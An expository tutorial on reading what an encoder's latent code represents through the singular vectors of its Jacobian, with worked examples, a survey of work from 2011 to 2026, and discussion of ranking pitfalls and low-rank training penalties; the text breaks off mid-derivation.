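# Using singular vectors of an encoder's Jacobian to inspect what a learned representation encodes

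## Encoders, latent codes and traversals

An encoder is a function, nearly always a neural network, that turns an input such as a photograph into a list of numbers, usually much shorter than the input. This list is the input's latent code, and the space of all such codes is the latent space. Most modern text-to-image systems generate latent codes and convert them to pixels only at the end, so it matters what a code holds. The code of a portrait might record the facial expression, the tint of the whole picture, or a mixture of both, and one can't tell which from the numbers alone. One way to find out is to change the code slightly, convert it back into a picture and see how the picture differs. The singular vectors of the encoder's Jacobian, the matrix of its first derivatives at one input, are one source of directions for these changes.

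Converting a code back into a picture requires a second network, a decoder, and the usual way to get both networks is to train an autoencoder. The encoder f maps an input x to a code f(x), and the decoder g maps a code back to an input. Training adjusts the two networks together until the reconstruction g(f(x)) is close to x, typically by minimizing the squared distance ‖x − g(f(x))‖² summed over a set of examples. Rifai, Muller and colleagues (2011), in *Learning invariant features through local space contraction*, trace the idea to the late 1980s, when researchers used it to compress data. If the code is shorter than the input, the networks have to keep the information needed for reconstruction and drop the rest. Training uses no labels, so nobody specifies attributes such as smiles or hair.

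Nothing in it picks out readable coordinates either. Take a trained autoencoder, rotate every code by the same rotation R, and give the decoder a first step that rotates back. Since g(R⁻¹Rf(x)) = g(f(x)), every reconstruction stays exactly as it was, and so does the training loss. Yet the first number of the new code is now a blend of many numbers of the old one. Reconstruction alone can't favour one set of axes over the other. (An encoder that squashes each number into a fixed range at the end makes the swap less free, but that gives the axes no human meaning.)

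Current models mostly confirm that the axes of a latent code are sometimes readable, but not reliably so. Santamaria, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications*, examined the encoders and decoders of five image generators, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to FLUX.2. These are variational autoencoders (VAEs), which encode each input as a narrow probability distribution over codes and are penalised when that distribution strays from a standard normal, though here the penalty's weight is only about a millionth. Each code has between 4 and 32 channels, with one number per channel for every patch of the image. Adding a constant to one channel and decoding changed the picture's colour, but usually along a mixture of colours, and two different channels could both turn the image green. However, when the team trained small models with just three channels,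 one channel controlled brightness and the other two controlled opposed pairs of colours, even in a plain autoencoder, where known theory gives no reason to expect this.

Santamaria and colleagues performed a latent traversal on those channels. A latent traversal moves a code step by step along one direction and decodes it at every step, so that the resulting images can be compared. The direction can be a single coordinate, as it was there, or any other line through the latent space. A traversal has a limited range. In the same experiments, the colour shift grew steadily with the offset, while edges and textures stayed nearly intact for small offsets but began to break up at larger ones.

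The aim of inspecting an encoder this way is to find which changes in the input affect the code, and whether those changes match a concept people have, such as a smile or a camera angle. A code may respond strongly to a mix of colour and texture that nobody would name. Even if the code contains some information, a later model may not use it. Santamaria and colleagues found clear colour directions in the latent space of the generator FLUX, yet when prompts gave numerical colours from a fine-grained standard list, FLUX by itself produced the requested colour only about 6% of the time. Steering the generation along colour directions raised that to 81%. Part of the original failure may come from how FLUX handles numbers in prompts, but its latent space contained the colour directions even when it got the colours wrong.

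### The Jacobian and its singular vectors

If single coordinates are a poor choice of direction, we can look for better ones in the encoder's Jacobian. The Jacobian J at an input x is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th code number changes as the j-th input number changes. For a small change δ to the input, the encoder f satisfies f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ. The change in the code is therefore approximately J times the change in the input, and J can be decomposed into singular vectors and singular values.

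Suppose an encoder maps three-pixel images to two-number codes, and its Jacobian at some image has the rows (2, 2, 1) and (2, 2, −1). Brightening either of the first two pixels raises both code numbers. Brightening the third pixel raises the first code number and lowers the second.

The singular value decomposition (SVD) factors any matrix J as UΣVᵀ. The columns uᵢ of U are the left-singular vectors, and the columns vᵢ of V are the right-singular vectors. Within each set, the vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Σ contains the singular values σᵢ, which are non-negative and in descending order. For each i, Jvᵢ = σᵢuᵢ, so a small step along vᵢ in the input moves the code σᵢ times as far along uᵢ.

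We can find them by hand from JJᵀ, the product of J and its transpose, which has rows (9, 7) and (7, 9). Its eigenvectors, the directions it stretches without turning, are (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 9 + 7 = 16 and 9 − 7 = 2. Scaling these vectors to length 1 gives u₁ and u₂, and the singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues, 4 and about 1.41. Each vᵢ is then Jᵀuᵢ/σᵢ. The input space is three-dimensional, so there is one more direction at right angles to both v₁ and v₂, and J maps it to zero.

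| d | Singular value | u, in latent space | v, in input space | Change to the image along v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71, 0) | pixels 1 and 2 brighten together |
| 2 | 1.41 | (0.71, −0.71) | (0, 0, 1) | pixel 3 brightens |
| 3 | 0 | none | (0.71, −0.71, 0) | pixel 1 brightens as pixel 2 darkens |

The u vectors have two entries because they are directions in latent space, and the v vectors have three because they are directions in input space. The difference in length is far larger with a real encoder, which makes it a quick way to tell the two apart. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applies the same decomposition to a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. It describes the right-singular vectors (v) as the directions the model reads and the left-singular vectors (u) as the directions the Jacobian writes, which makes the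 distinction easier to remember.

The example also shows the problem with moving one coordinate at a time. The smallest image change that raises the first code number by 1 and leaves the second unchanged is (0.125, 0.125, 0.5), which alters all three pixels by unequal amounts. A step of 1 along u₁ corresponds to (0.18, 0.18, 0), which contains only the first pattern. No small step in latent space corresponds to the third pattern, because to first order that pattern doesn't change the code.

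### The data manifold and its tangent space

An encoder that doesn't respond to some change in its input may have lost nothing, because real data may rarely vary in that way. Random pixels practically never form a face, so the images that do must fill a tiny part of pixel space. Researchers usually assume that real data lie near a curved surface, called the data manifold, that has far fewer dimensions than the space around it. In *A Generative Process for Sampling Contractive Auto-Encoders*, Rifai, Bengio and colleagues (2012) assume that data needn't lie exactly on the manifold, but that their probability falls very quickly as one moves off it. The tangent space at a point is the flat set of directions in which one can move from the point and stay on the manifold, to first order. For an image of a handwritten 3, shifting the digit slightly to the left is such a direction, but scattering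 grey specks over the page is not.

If the first two pixels match in every image of the three-pixel data set, the images lie on a plane. Because the plane is flat, it is its own tangent space at every point. The vectors v₁ and v₂ span the plane, and v₃ is perpendicular to it. An encoder with the Jacobian above therefore responds to every change that occurs in the data but not to changes along v₃, which never occur.

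In *Geometry and Generalization*, Agarwala, Dees and colleagues (2021) hypothesize that the singular vectors of the encoder's derivative at a data point pick out the most important local features of the data manifold. Whether this holds for trained encoders is an empirical question. They also note that in ordinary training, the reconstruction error is the only check that the decoder undoes the encoder. Training never directly compares the derivatives of the two networks, although a traversal depends on both.

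### The procedure

To inspect an encoder f at an input x, we compute the code f(x) and the SVD of the Jacobian J at x, then choose a left-singular vector u_d, normally one with a large singular value. We decode f(x) + αu_d for several positive and negative distances α and compare the resulting images side by side to see what changes and what stays the same.

### From 2011 to 2024

The practice of decomposing an encoder's Jacobian goes back to the contractive autoencoder, which Rifai and colleagues introduced in 2011. They added to the reconstruction error a penalty on the sum of the squared entries of J, which encourages the code to change as little as possible whichever way the input moves. The encoder must still respond to changes that lead from one plausible input to another, since the decoder can't rebuild two different images from one code. The remaining sensitivity should therefore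 lie along the tangent space. To test this, they averaged the singular values of J over a validation set of small grey-scale photographs. The contractive model had a few large values followed by a steep drop. A denoising autoencoder, which learns to restore corrupted inputs, came closest to this pattern, and ordinary autoencoders did not show it. This is evidence about how many directions an encoder responds to, but not about what those directions depict. It also suggests caution in interpreting the singular vectors as tangent directions when the encoder had no such training.

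For an image encoder, each right-singular vector of the Jacobian has one entry per pixel, so it can be displayed as a picture. *The Manifold Tangent Classifier* (Rifai, Dauphin and colleagues, 2011) used this to show what the model had learned about the data manifold, though its main purpose was classification. For handwritten digits, the leading vectors were mostly small shifts and rotations. For colour photographs, they seemed to be changes in the parts of objects, and for news stories they added or removed groups of similar words. Small shifts and rotations don't change which digit an image shows, so Rifai and colleagues trained a classifier on top of the encoder with a penalty for responding to the leading directions. The error on the standard MNIST digit test fell from 1.04% to 0.81%. The code was strongly sensitive to these changes, but the classifier was more accurate when it was trained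 to respond to them less.

A year later, Rifai and colleagues applied the same idea in latent space. To generate new samples from a contractive autoencoder, they drew random noise ε, moved the code by JJᵀε and decoded the result. This step is approximately how far the code moves when the input shifts by Jᵀε. Because JJᵀ = UΣ²Uᵀ, the step tends to be larger along left-singular vectors with large singular values. In the three-pixel example, it would stretch the noise by 16 along u₁ and by only 2 along u₂. These steps followed mixtures of the u vectors to produce samples, and nobody was moving along one vector at a time to see what it did.

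That kind of walk came from work on image generators, mainly generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to turn random codes into pictures that a second network can't tell from real ones. A GAN generator maps codes to images, the reverse of an encoder, so its latent directions are the right-singular vectors of its Jacobian rather than the left. Ramesh, Choi and LeCun (2018), in *A Spectral Regularizer for Unsupervised Disentanglement*, observed that changing a single latent number in a GAN typically alters the output unpredictably, whereas moving along the leading singular vectors tended to change isolated attributes. For one face, the first two vectors changed hair length and the way the head was turned, and the sixth and seventh changed hair colour. Wang and Ponce (2021), in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and Its Applications*, ran a related analysis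 on a range of GANs, using a measure of image difference that approximates human judgement instead of raw pixel distance. In every GAN, a few directions accounted for most of the visible change. In models of faces, the top directions turned the head or altered apparent sex or age.

The closest method to the encoder method in this line of work is probably that of Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021) in *Do Not Escape From the Manifold*. They studied StyleGAN2, a generator that maps random noise to an intermediate code and then produces an image from that code. They took the Jacobian of the first stage only, so the latent space is the output of the map, and traversed along its left-singular vectors (which their paper calls v, the opposite of the convention here). Over long steps, the faces degraded much less than they did along directions from two methods that use the same directions everywhere.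 In *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023) applied the decomposition to diffusion models, which make images by removing noise in stages. They took the Jacobian from the noisy image to the network's internal features, interpreted each v as a signal to which the model responds strongly and the matching u as its internal representation, and edited real photographs by moving along v.

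In *Nuclear Norm Regularization for Deep Learning*, Scarvelis and Solomon (2024) trained an ordinary autoencoder on photographs of faces, with a penalty that favours Jacobians of low rank. They traversed its latent space along rays f(x) + αu_d, where f(x) is the code of a training image x. They compared the decoded faces with traversals from an unpenalized autoencoder and from a β-VAE, a variational autoencoder with a heavier penalty on its codes. They moved along the u vectors and decoded the results, whereas the 2011 work had displayed the v vectors as images.

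## What a left-singular vector of the encoder's Jacobian tells you

The first left-singular vector, u₁, is the direction in which the code moves when a small input change δ of fixed length moves it as far as possible. To see why, we can take the length of δ as one unit and write δ = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + …, where the vᵢ are the right-singular vectors and the squared coefficients add up to 1. Since Jvᵢ = σᵢuᵢ, the code moves by c₁σ₁u₁ + c₂σ₂u₂ + …, and the squared length of that movement is c₁²σ₁² + c₂²σ₂² + …. This is a weighted average of the squared singular values, so it can't exceed σ₁², and it reaches σ₁² when δ lies along v₁. Park and colleagues define v₁ as the unit vector v that makes Jv longest, v₂ as the one that does so among unit vectors perpendicular to v₁, and so on.

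So v₁ is the worst-chosen nudge, the one that disturbs the code most, and u₁ is the direction in which it sends the code.

It helps to picture all the nudges at once. *Parametric Electromagnetic Information* (2026) does this for electromagnetic fields that depend on a few parameters: a small ball of parameter values turns into an ellipse of fields. An encoder does the same to a small ball of inputs around x. The ellipse lies in latent space, its axes point along the u vectors, and the half-length of each axis is the ball's radius times σ. For the three-pixel encoder, a ball of radius 0.01 becomes an ellipse that reaches 0.04 along u₁ and 0.014 along u₂. An axis has no front or back, so the sign of u_d is arbitrary, and whether a positive α adds a smile or removes one is an accident of the software. (If two singular values are equal, the choice of axes between them is arbitrary too.)

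The smallest input change that moves the code one unit along u_d is v_d/σ_d, which has length 1/σ_d. In the three-pixel example, this length is 0.25 for u₁ and 0.71 for u₂. The leading direction, u₁, is the one in which moving the code one unit takes the smallest input change. This derivation doesn't involve the decoder, any other data point, or what a person would see.

You can see which changes an encoder responds to by displaying its v vectors as pictures, as in the 2011 work. Santamaria and colleagues did this for their five image encoders, but they took the vectors from a linear approximation fitted to a million small image patches rather than from the Jacobian at one image. The pictures showed changes in brightness and in opposed pairs of colours.

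### Where the codes of real data can go

Each u with a non-zero σ is a direction in which some change of input moves the code. Together these vectors span the image of J, the set of all movements Jδ. Scarvelis and Solomon take the leading u vectors as an approximate basis for the tangent space of the latent manifold, which is the set of codes that real data produce.

The left-singular vectors of the encoder's Jacobian J with nonzero singular values span the image of J, which can include directions in which the codes of real data don't vary. When real data vary around x, the input moves along a tangent direction t of the data manifold and the code moves by Jt. The tangent space of the set of codes is therefore J applied to the tangent space of the data, which lies inside the image of J but can be much smaller. For example, if the data lie on a line in the plane and the encoder copies its input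 unchanged, J is the identity matrix and its left-singular vectors span the whole plane, but the codes stay on the line.

With a large encoder, the u vectors can span the entire latent space, and then we learn nothing from the fact that they span the image of J. For example, Scarvelis and Solomon's codes have 700 numbers and the encoder's input has thousands more, and a Jacobian of that shape normally has 700 non-zero singular values. We can hope to interpret only a group of leading vectors ahead of a clear drop in σ, and only if the changes the encoder responds to strongly are ones that occur in data.

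### The first direction can change the picture least

A traversal shows how the decoder's output changes after a step along u_d, and the encoder's ranking of directions may predict that change poorly. For example, a linear decoder might map the code (z₁, z₂) to (4z₁, z₂, 0), so its matrix D has rows (4, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). Every data point has a zero third coordinate. The encoder is the pseudoinverse of D, which undoes D on its outputs and sends everything perpendicular to them to zero. Its rows are (1/4, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the encoder and decoder together reconstruct the data perfectly.

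The encoder's singular values are 1 and 1/4, so u₁ is the z₂ axis and u₂ is the z₁ axis. A unit step along u₁ changes the decoded output by 1, compared with 4 for a unit step along u₂, so the decoder is least sensitive to the encoder's first direction.

If the decoder stretches z₁ fourfold, an encoder that undoes it has to shrink by the same factor. The non-zero singular values of a matrix's pseudoinverse are the reciprocals of the matrix's own, so their order reverses. With such an encoder and decoder, equal steps of size α along every u would change the picture least along the encoder's top-ranked direction.

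Some autoencoders tie their weights, so the encoder's matrix is the transpose of the decoder's. In the example, the encoder becomes Dᵀ, with rows (4, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and z₁ ranks first for both the encoder and the decoder. But this pair no longer reconstructs its input exactly. It encodes (4, 1, 0) as (16, 1), then decodes that to (64, 1, 0). A linear pair with tied weights can reconstruct its data exactly only if the singular values in use are all 1, and equal singular values don't rank the directions.

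The encoder and decoder can still order directions the same way when reconstruction is slightly imperfect. Take a linear autoencoder whose loss is half the mean squared error plus λ/2 times the sum of its squared weights. At the optimum, the encoder is the transpose of the decoder, even when their weights aren't tied, and both have a singular value of √(1 − λ/s²) for each data direction whose variance s² exceeds λ. With λ = 0.5 and variances of 100 and 1, the singular values are 0.997 and 0.71, so the same direction comes first in the encoder, the decoder and the data. The order of the u vectors therefore depends on how the network was trained, and we can't assume that it is reversed or that it isn't.

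### When the reversal carries over to real networks

For nonlinear maps, the reversal holds at x under two conditions. The encoder f and decoder g must undo each other on the data, to first order as well as at single points, and the encoder must not respond to input changes perpendicular to the decoder's output surface. To see why, let J_g be the decoder's Jacobian at f(x). If f(g(z)) = z for all codes z near f(x), differentiating gives JJ_g = I. Any input change splits into a part along the surface, J_g w for some latent step w, and a part perpendicular to it. J sends the first part to w and the second to zero, which is how the pseudoinverse of J_g is defined. So J is that pseudoinverse, and its singular values are the reciprocals of the decoder's.

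(If the latent space has more dimensions than the data manifold, the encoder can only undo the decoder for codes that data produce. The argument then covers steps within the set of codes, and reconstruction puts no constraint on what the decoder does outside it.)

Gropp, Atzmon and Lipman (2020), in *Isometric Autoencoders*, train an encoder and decoder to behave this way. The encoder approximately projects an input to the nearest point on the decoder's surface and returns that point's code. They also train the decoder to preserve lengths, which pushes every singular value to 1. In a perfect version of their model, the singular values would all be equal, so no direction would rank first.

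Ordinary training guarantees neither condition. It never compares the derivatives of the two networks, and Agarwala and colleagues add that it may not even bring the error on the training points to zero. The decode-encode map, which decodes a code and encodes the result again, can be used to measure how far a pair falls short of the first condition. Its Jacobian is the product JJ_g, and if the first condition held for every latent direction, all its eigenvalues would be 1. *Self-Supervised Learning of Universal Latent Spaces for Operator Learning* (2026) plots these eigenvalues at many real codes of a model for physical fields. An eigenvalue near zero marks a latent direction that has no visible effect on the decoded field, so the encoder can't recover it. The eigenvalues of the remaining directions had a spread of imaginary parts, so decoding and re-encoding partly turned some directions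 into others as well as rescaling them.

The second condition can fail even when reconstruction is perfect. If the first row of the example's encoder is changed to (1/4, 0, 3), the codes and reconstructions stay the same, because the third input number is zero in all the data. But the singular values become 3.01 and 1, and z₁ now ranks first. The corresponding right-singular vector v₁ is about (0.08, 0, 0.997), which is almost entirely a change in the third input number. The encoder's order now matches the decoder's, but only because the encoder is sensitive to a change that never occurs in the data.

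In theory, training on corrupted inputs removes this kind of sensitivity. In *MaDeL*, Kim, Ye and Kim (2026) analyse an encoder and decoder that learn to recover clean data from a noisy copy. For data on a flat subspace, with a code no larger than the subspace's dimension, they prove that the best encoder has zero response to every perpendicular direction. For smooth curved manifolds the result holds locally, to leading order, and a test on a two-dimensional spiral agreed with it. Ordinary autoencoding has no such guarantee because the encoder is never trained on inputs off the manifold. In exchange, the denoising pair meets the first condition slightly less well, because it shrinks a direction with data variance λ by the factor λ/(λ + s²), where s² is the noise variance. With noise of variance 0.1, a direction of variance 100 keeps 99.9% of its length and a direction of variance 1 keeps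 91%.

If the encoder is already trained, we can instead remove off-manifold sensitivity from the calculation. *Degree-of-freedom and optimization-dynamic effects on the observability of Kuramoto-Sivashinsky systems* (2025) does this for measurements of a chaotic physical system. It extracts from the decoder's Jacobian a matrix Q whose perpendicular unit columns span the tangent space, then computes the SVD of the measurement map's Jacobian times Q. The same method works for an encoder if we decompose JQ instead of J. In the altered example, Q keeps the first two input numbers, and JQ again has the singular values 1 and 1/4. The result depends on the decoder's accuracy, because Q describes the decoder's surface and not the data.

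The derivation also gives a quick check of whether the reversal applies to a particular vector. If both conditions hold, decoding a small step along u_d changes the picture along v_d, and σ_d J_g u_d equals v_d. In the altered example, σ₁Du₁ is about (12, 0, 0), which is very different from v₁.

### Sensitivity is not variance

A direction can also matter because codes vary a lot along it, which is a separate property from sensitivity. If the first input number of the original encoder, with rows (1/4, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), has variance 100 and the second has variance 1, the codes have variance 100/16 = 6.25 along z₁ and 1 along z₂. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the codes spread most, therefore ranks z₁ first, while the Jacobian's singular values rank z₂ first.

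| Latent direction | Encoder's singular value | Decoder's singular value | Variance of the codes | Variance in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 0.25 | 4 | 6.25 | 100 |
| z₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both rankings are correct. The encoder responds weakly to the first input number, but that number varies so much that it still accounts for most of the variation in the codes.

To rank directions by variance using the Jacobian, we have to include how the inputs vary. Let C be the covariance matrix of small changes around x, which records how much each input number varies and which ones vary together. To first order, the codes have covariance JCJᵀ. Chung and Kim (2026) derive this formula in *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* for the random alterations that many training methods apply to images. The eigenvectors of JCJᵀ are the left-singular vectors of JC^½, where C^½ is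 the matrix square root of C. In the example, JC^½ has singular values 2.5 and 1, and z₁ comes first, as in PCA.

If C is a multiple of the identity, JC^½ has the same left-singular vectors as J. The plain SVD therefore ranks directions as if all input changes of the same length were equally likely. This is a bad assumption for photographs, because neighbouring pixels tend to vary together, which makes a change in lighting far more common than random speckle of the same length. C also has to describe variation near x, for example among close neighbours of x or under known transformations. The covariance of a whole data set includes points too far from x for J to describe what the encoder does there.

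The input to the first stage of a StyleGAN-type generator is noise with the same variance in every direction, so σ_d is roughly how far typical codes spread along u_d. *Trained Latent Space Navigation to Prevent Lack of Photorealism in Generated Images* (2023) edits images by moving along these left-singular vectors. At every step, it uses the singular values to recompute how far the code may go along each one. The same rule would be wrong for an image encoder unless the calculation included the data's covariance.

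Chung and Kim's measurements show that the variance of an encoder's codes and the encoder's sensitivity can be spread over directions very differently. For each of 26 pretrained vision encoders, they computed how evenly the variance of its codes spreads over directions and, from the leading singular values of J, an effective number of directions to which the encoder is sensitive. A masked autoencoder (MAE), trained to fill in hidden parts of images, had about two thirds of its variance in a single direction, but its effective number of sensitive directions was 27.9, the fourth highest. A large ConvNeXt classifier had no more than about 11% of its variance in any one direction, but its effective number of sensitive directions was 14.1, the lowest of the 26.

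Chung and Kim also had the encoders match pictures by which shape stood in which position, when the matching pictures shared no colours. Accuracy correlated with the count of sensitive directions at 0.69 and with the spread of variance at only 0.10. A high count is not a sign of quality, though, because that same MAE scored 18%, below the 25% expected from guessing, and untrained networks had higher counts on average than trained ones. The study measures how many directions an encoder responds to, and gives little evidence of what any single direction depicts.

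When equal steps in a latent space always produce equal changes in the output, singular values can't rank the directions, so the ranking has to use variance instead. *Rate-Distortion Optimization Guided Autoencoder for Isometric Embedding in Euclidean Latent Space* (2019) trains such an autoencoder and orders its latent coordinates by variance. Traversing the top three coordinates changed the image strongly. Coordinates ranked around twentieth had a smaller but visible effect, and those around two-hundredth had almost none.

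### The vectors depend on the units of the input

The order of the left-singular vectors depends on the units used for each input. Suppose we record the example's first input number in units ten times as large, so that 40 becomes 4. The encoder's first row must then be (2.5, 0, 0) to produce the same codes. The Jacobian's singular values are now 2.5 and 1, so z₁ comes first.

That change of units divides the first number by its standard deviation, 10. The second already has a standard deviation of 1, so the result is the same as the covariance-weighted version. In general, JC^½ is the Jacobian with input changes measured in standard deviations.

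Changing the input coordinates can change the u vectors, unless the change is only a rotation. Scarvelis and Solomon gave their encoder frequency coefficients instead of pixels, using a discrete cosine transform, which describes an image as a sum of smooth waves. If the transform is scaled to preserve lengths, it only rotates pixel space, which rewrites the v vectors in new coordinates and leaves every u and σ the same. With a different scaling, some frequencies get more weight than others and the u vectors can change. Scarvelis and Solomon also kept only the low-frequency coefficients. Unlike a rotation, this removes finer detail before it reaches the encoder, so no u vector can represent that detail.

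One could also measure input changes by how different two pictures look to people. If the squared distance for a small change δ is δᵀMδ, with M an invertible matrix, the u vectors become the left-singular vectors of JM^(−½). The first direction then corresponds to the barely visible change that moves the code furthest. This is useful for studying robustness, but it is a risky way to find meaningful attributes, because a change that people can't see has almost no length under this measure and can therefore rank first. Restricting the calculation to the tangent space with Q should reduce the problem.

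*JLD* (2026) uses an encoder's sensitivity to define a perceptual distance. It averages JᵀJ over many images and positions, where J here is the derivative of the encoder's output with respect to features inside the network. It compares images along the 64 directions to which the output is most sensitive under this average. These directions are on the input side of the map, like the v vectors, and are the same for every image.

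### They also depend on the scale of the latent space

The rotation R that mixes up single coordinates doesn't mix up the singular vectors. If we replace every code z by Rz, the Jacobian becomes RJ = (RU)ΣVᵀ. The u vectors rotate with the codes, σ and v don't change, and a traversal along the rotated u_d shows the same pictures as before.

Stretching the code can change how its directions rank. If we multiply the example's first code number, z₁, by 8 and have the decoder first divide it by 8, the reconstructions stay the same, but the encoder's singular values become 2 and 1, and z₁ now ranks first. Multiplying by 4 instead makes both values 1, so neither direction ranks above the other. A shear, which slants one axis towards another, changes the directions themselves. If we replace (z₁, z₂) by (z₁ + z₂, z₂) and have the decoder reverse this, a unit step along the second singular vector changes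 the decoder's first output by 5.66 and its second by −0.72. Before the shear, a step along either singular vector changed only one output.

We can't tell from reconstruction error which of these latent spaces is right. Kim and colleagues find the same freedom in their denoising model, where one can multiply the optimal encoder by any invertible matrix and adjust the decoder to compensate. Chung and Kim similarly argue that when networks are trained to fill in masked images, the training loss barely constrains the relative sizes of the singular values.

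Gropp and colleagues measured how much trained autoencoders arbitrarily stretch their latent space, using three curved surfaces in three-dimensional space with training points spread evenly over each. They laid a grid over the latent space, decoded it, and compared the length of every grid edge before and after. With the average ratio set to 1, the standard deviation of the ratios was between 1.29 and 1.85 for an ordinary autoencoder, between 0.02 and 0.07 for their length-preserving model, and somewhere in between for a contractive autoencoder. These figures pool differences between places with differences between directions, so we can't tell from them how often a ranking would flip. They do show that an unconstrained autoencoder can stretch some parts of its latent space far more than others without any reason in the data.

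Anything in training that fixes the latent scale therefore helps determine the ranking. A penalty on J does this, and so does the prior of a β-VAE, whose effect on the ranking can be derived exactly in the linear case.

### The alternative: the decoder's Jacobian

To measure visible change, we can use the decoder's Jacobian, J_g. A small latent step w changes the output by J_g w, whose squared length is wᵀGw with G = J_gᵀJ_g. This matrix is called the pullback metric because it carries the distance between outputs back to the codes. Its eigenvectors are the right-singular vectors of J_g, and its eigenvalues are the squared singular values. In the example, G has 16 and 1 on its diagonal, so z₁ ranks first. Rao, Qu and Moyer (2025), in *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space*, use only the diagonal entries to score single coordinates, since the i-th entry is the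 squared output change per unit change in the i-th code number.

The name can mislead, because a metric can be pulled back through any smooth map. Park and colleagues pull theirs back through an encoding map, which gives JᵀJ. That matrix measures changes to the input, and its eigenvectors are the v vectors. The encoder's u vectors are the eigenvectors of JJᵀ, which is the inverse of G under the two conditions for the reversal. An ideal encoder and decoder therefore share one set of directions but rank them in opposite orders. In a real pair the directions can differ, because J includes the encoder's response to changes off the manifold, while G does not depend on the encoder.

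The encoder's Jacobian shows which input changes shift the code most and where they shift it. This is what matters when the code will go to a classifier or a similarity search and never be decoded. The decoder's Jacobian shows which code changes alter the picture most, which is what matters for image editing. Traversing the code along the encoder's left-singular vectors u_d combines the two, because the encoder determines the direction and the decoder determines what appears. It makes sense to report the length of J_g u_d next to σ_d, so that a reader can tell whether a direction has a weak visible effect or the step was just too short.

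Wang and Ponce tested their perceptual version of this ranking by showing 185 participants image changes from four generators. Participants saw a change for 93.5% of the top ten directions, 89.8% of random directions perpendicular to the leading ones, and 48.5% of the bottom ten, even though the steps along the top directions were 5 to 10 times shorter. They also rated the top directions as slightly more consistent from image to image, but no easier to describe than the random ones, with difficulty scores of 4.91 and 4.82 out of 9. Ranking directions by visible change therefore predicts whether people will see a change, but seems to be much worse at predicting whether they can describe it.

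The decoder's ranking has its own bias when distance is measured in plain pixels. Rao and colleagues observe that large singular values of an image decoder appear to correspond to fine pixel changes, such as edges and textures. A direction that sharpens every hair can rank above one that turns the head if the sharpening alters more pixel values.

Large singular values don't always mark the directions in which data vary. A diffusion model contains a score function, which gives the direction in which a noisy image should move to become more probable. *Be Tangential to Manifold* (Saito and Matsubara, 2025) uses the Jacobian of this function. Its small singular values correspond to directions tangent to the data manifold, and its large ones correspond to directions off the manifold, because the score changes fastest when an image leaves it.

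## Training an encoder so that few directions matter

If many of an encoder's Jacobian's singular values are about the same size, the first few left-singular vectors matter little more than the others, and a tiny change to the Jacobian can turn them a long way. Suppose a 2×2 Jacobian has 1.01 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so that u₁ lies along the first axis. Changing both zeros to 0.01 turns u₁ by about 32 degrees. With 5 and 1 on the diagonal, the same change turns it by about 0.14 degrees. A slightly different photograph could easily alter a Jacobian that much, so walking along individual vectors only makes sense if the singular values fall off steeply. Not every encoder has this steep drop, but we can train one to have it.

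The obvious quantity to penalize is the rank of J, the number of non-zero singular values, but rank changes in whole-number jumps and so has no useful gradient for training. *Autoencoders for a manifold learning problem with a Jacobian rank constraint* (2023) gets around this with a penalty that forces the rank of the whole autoencoder's Jacobian down to a chosen number at selected data points. The algorithm takes time proportional to the cube of the input size, which is already a serious limit for a 32-by-32 grey image, with about a thousand inputs.

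### Nuclear norm and squared Frobenius norm

The nuclear norm ‖J‖\*, the sum of the singular values, is the usual substitute for rank. The contractive autoencoder instead penalises the squared Frobenius norm ‖J‖_F², the sum of the squared entries of J, which equals the sum of the squared singular values. An encoder with singular values 5 and 0 and one with singular values 3 and 4 both have a squared Frobenius norm of 25, so the contractive penalty doesn't distinguish them. Their nuclear norms are 5 and 7, so a nuclear norm penalty is lower for the first encoder, which responds in only one direction.

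The two penalties also treat small singular values differently. Suppose we approximate a matrix with singular values 4 and 0.4 by minimizing half the squared error plus 0.5 times the nuclear norm. The best approximation subtracts 0.5 from each singular value, stopping at zero, which gives 3.5 and 0. If we replace the nuclear norm with half the squared Frobenius norm and keep the same weight, both values are divided by 1.5, which gives 2.67 and 0.27 and leaves the first ten times the second.

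Contractive autoencoders still ended up with a few large singular values, probably because the encoder must stay sensitive to the directions in which training images differ in order to reconstruct them. In *Contractive Auto-Encoders*, Rifai, Vincent and colleagues (2011) measured the encoder's overall sensitivity by the average Frobenius norm of its Jacobian. On handwritten digits, this was 0.00007 with the penalty and 0.00175 without it. About 86% of the penalized encoder's units were saturated, compared with 50% of the plain autoencoder's. A saturated unit's output is so close to 0 or 1 that a small input change barely alters it. This insensitivity is local. As Rifai and colleagues moved away from a validation image, the encoder contracted distances less at first, so its Jacobian at the image was a poor guide to its behavior further out.

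A squared Frobenius penalty can therefore produce a low-rank Jacobian when the rest of the training objective requires the encoder to be sensitive to only a few directions. A nuclear norm penalty directly favors low rank, but experiments are needed to show whether this helps in practice.

Both penalties act on the Jacobian at each data point, so the directions they preserve can differ from one face to the next. *Learning Low-Rank Latent Spaces with Simple Deterministic Autoencoder* (2023) instead applies the nuclear norm to a single linear layer between the encoder and decoder, which lowers the rank of the entire latent space. If the codes lie on a circle, that layer has to keep two dimensions because a circle doesn't fit in a line, even though the encoder's Jacobian can have rank one at every point.

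### Two cheap penalties in place of an expensive one

Penalizing ‖J‖\* directly requires computing a Jacobian and its SVD for every training image at every step, and differentiating through both. Scarvelis and Solomon calculate that for a network that maps one 1024×1024 colour image to another, the Jacobian alone would need nearly 40 terabytes of memory. Their face encoder is much smaller, with 700 outputs and about 19,200 inputs, so one Jacobian needs only about 54 megabytes, but the repeated SVDs would still be slow.

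They avoid the SVD with an identity that Rennie and Srebro used in 2005 to predict people's preferences. If we write a matrix A as a product PS, then

‖A‖\* = min ½(‖P‖_F² + ‖S‖_F²),

where the minimum runs over all ways of factoring A. (Scarvelis and Solomon call the factors U and Vᵀ, but they aren't the matrices of singular vectors.)

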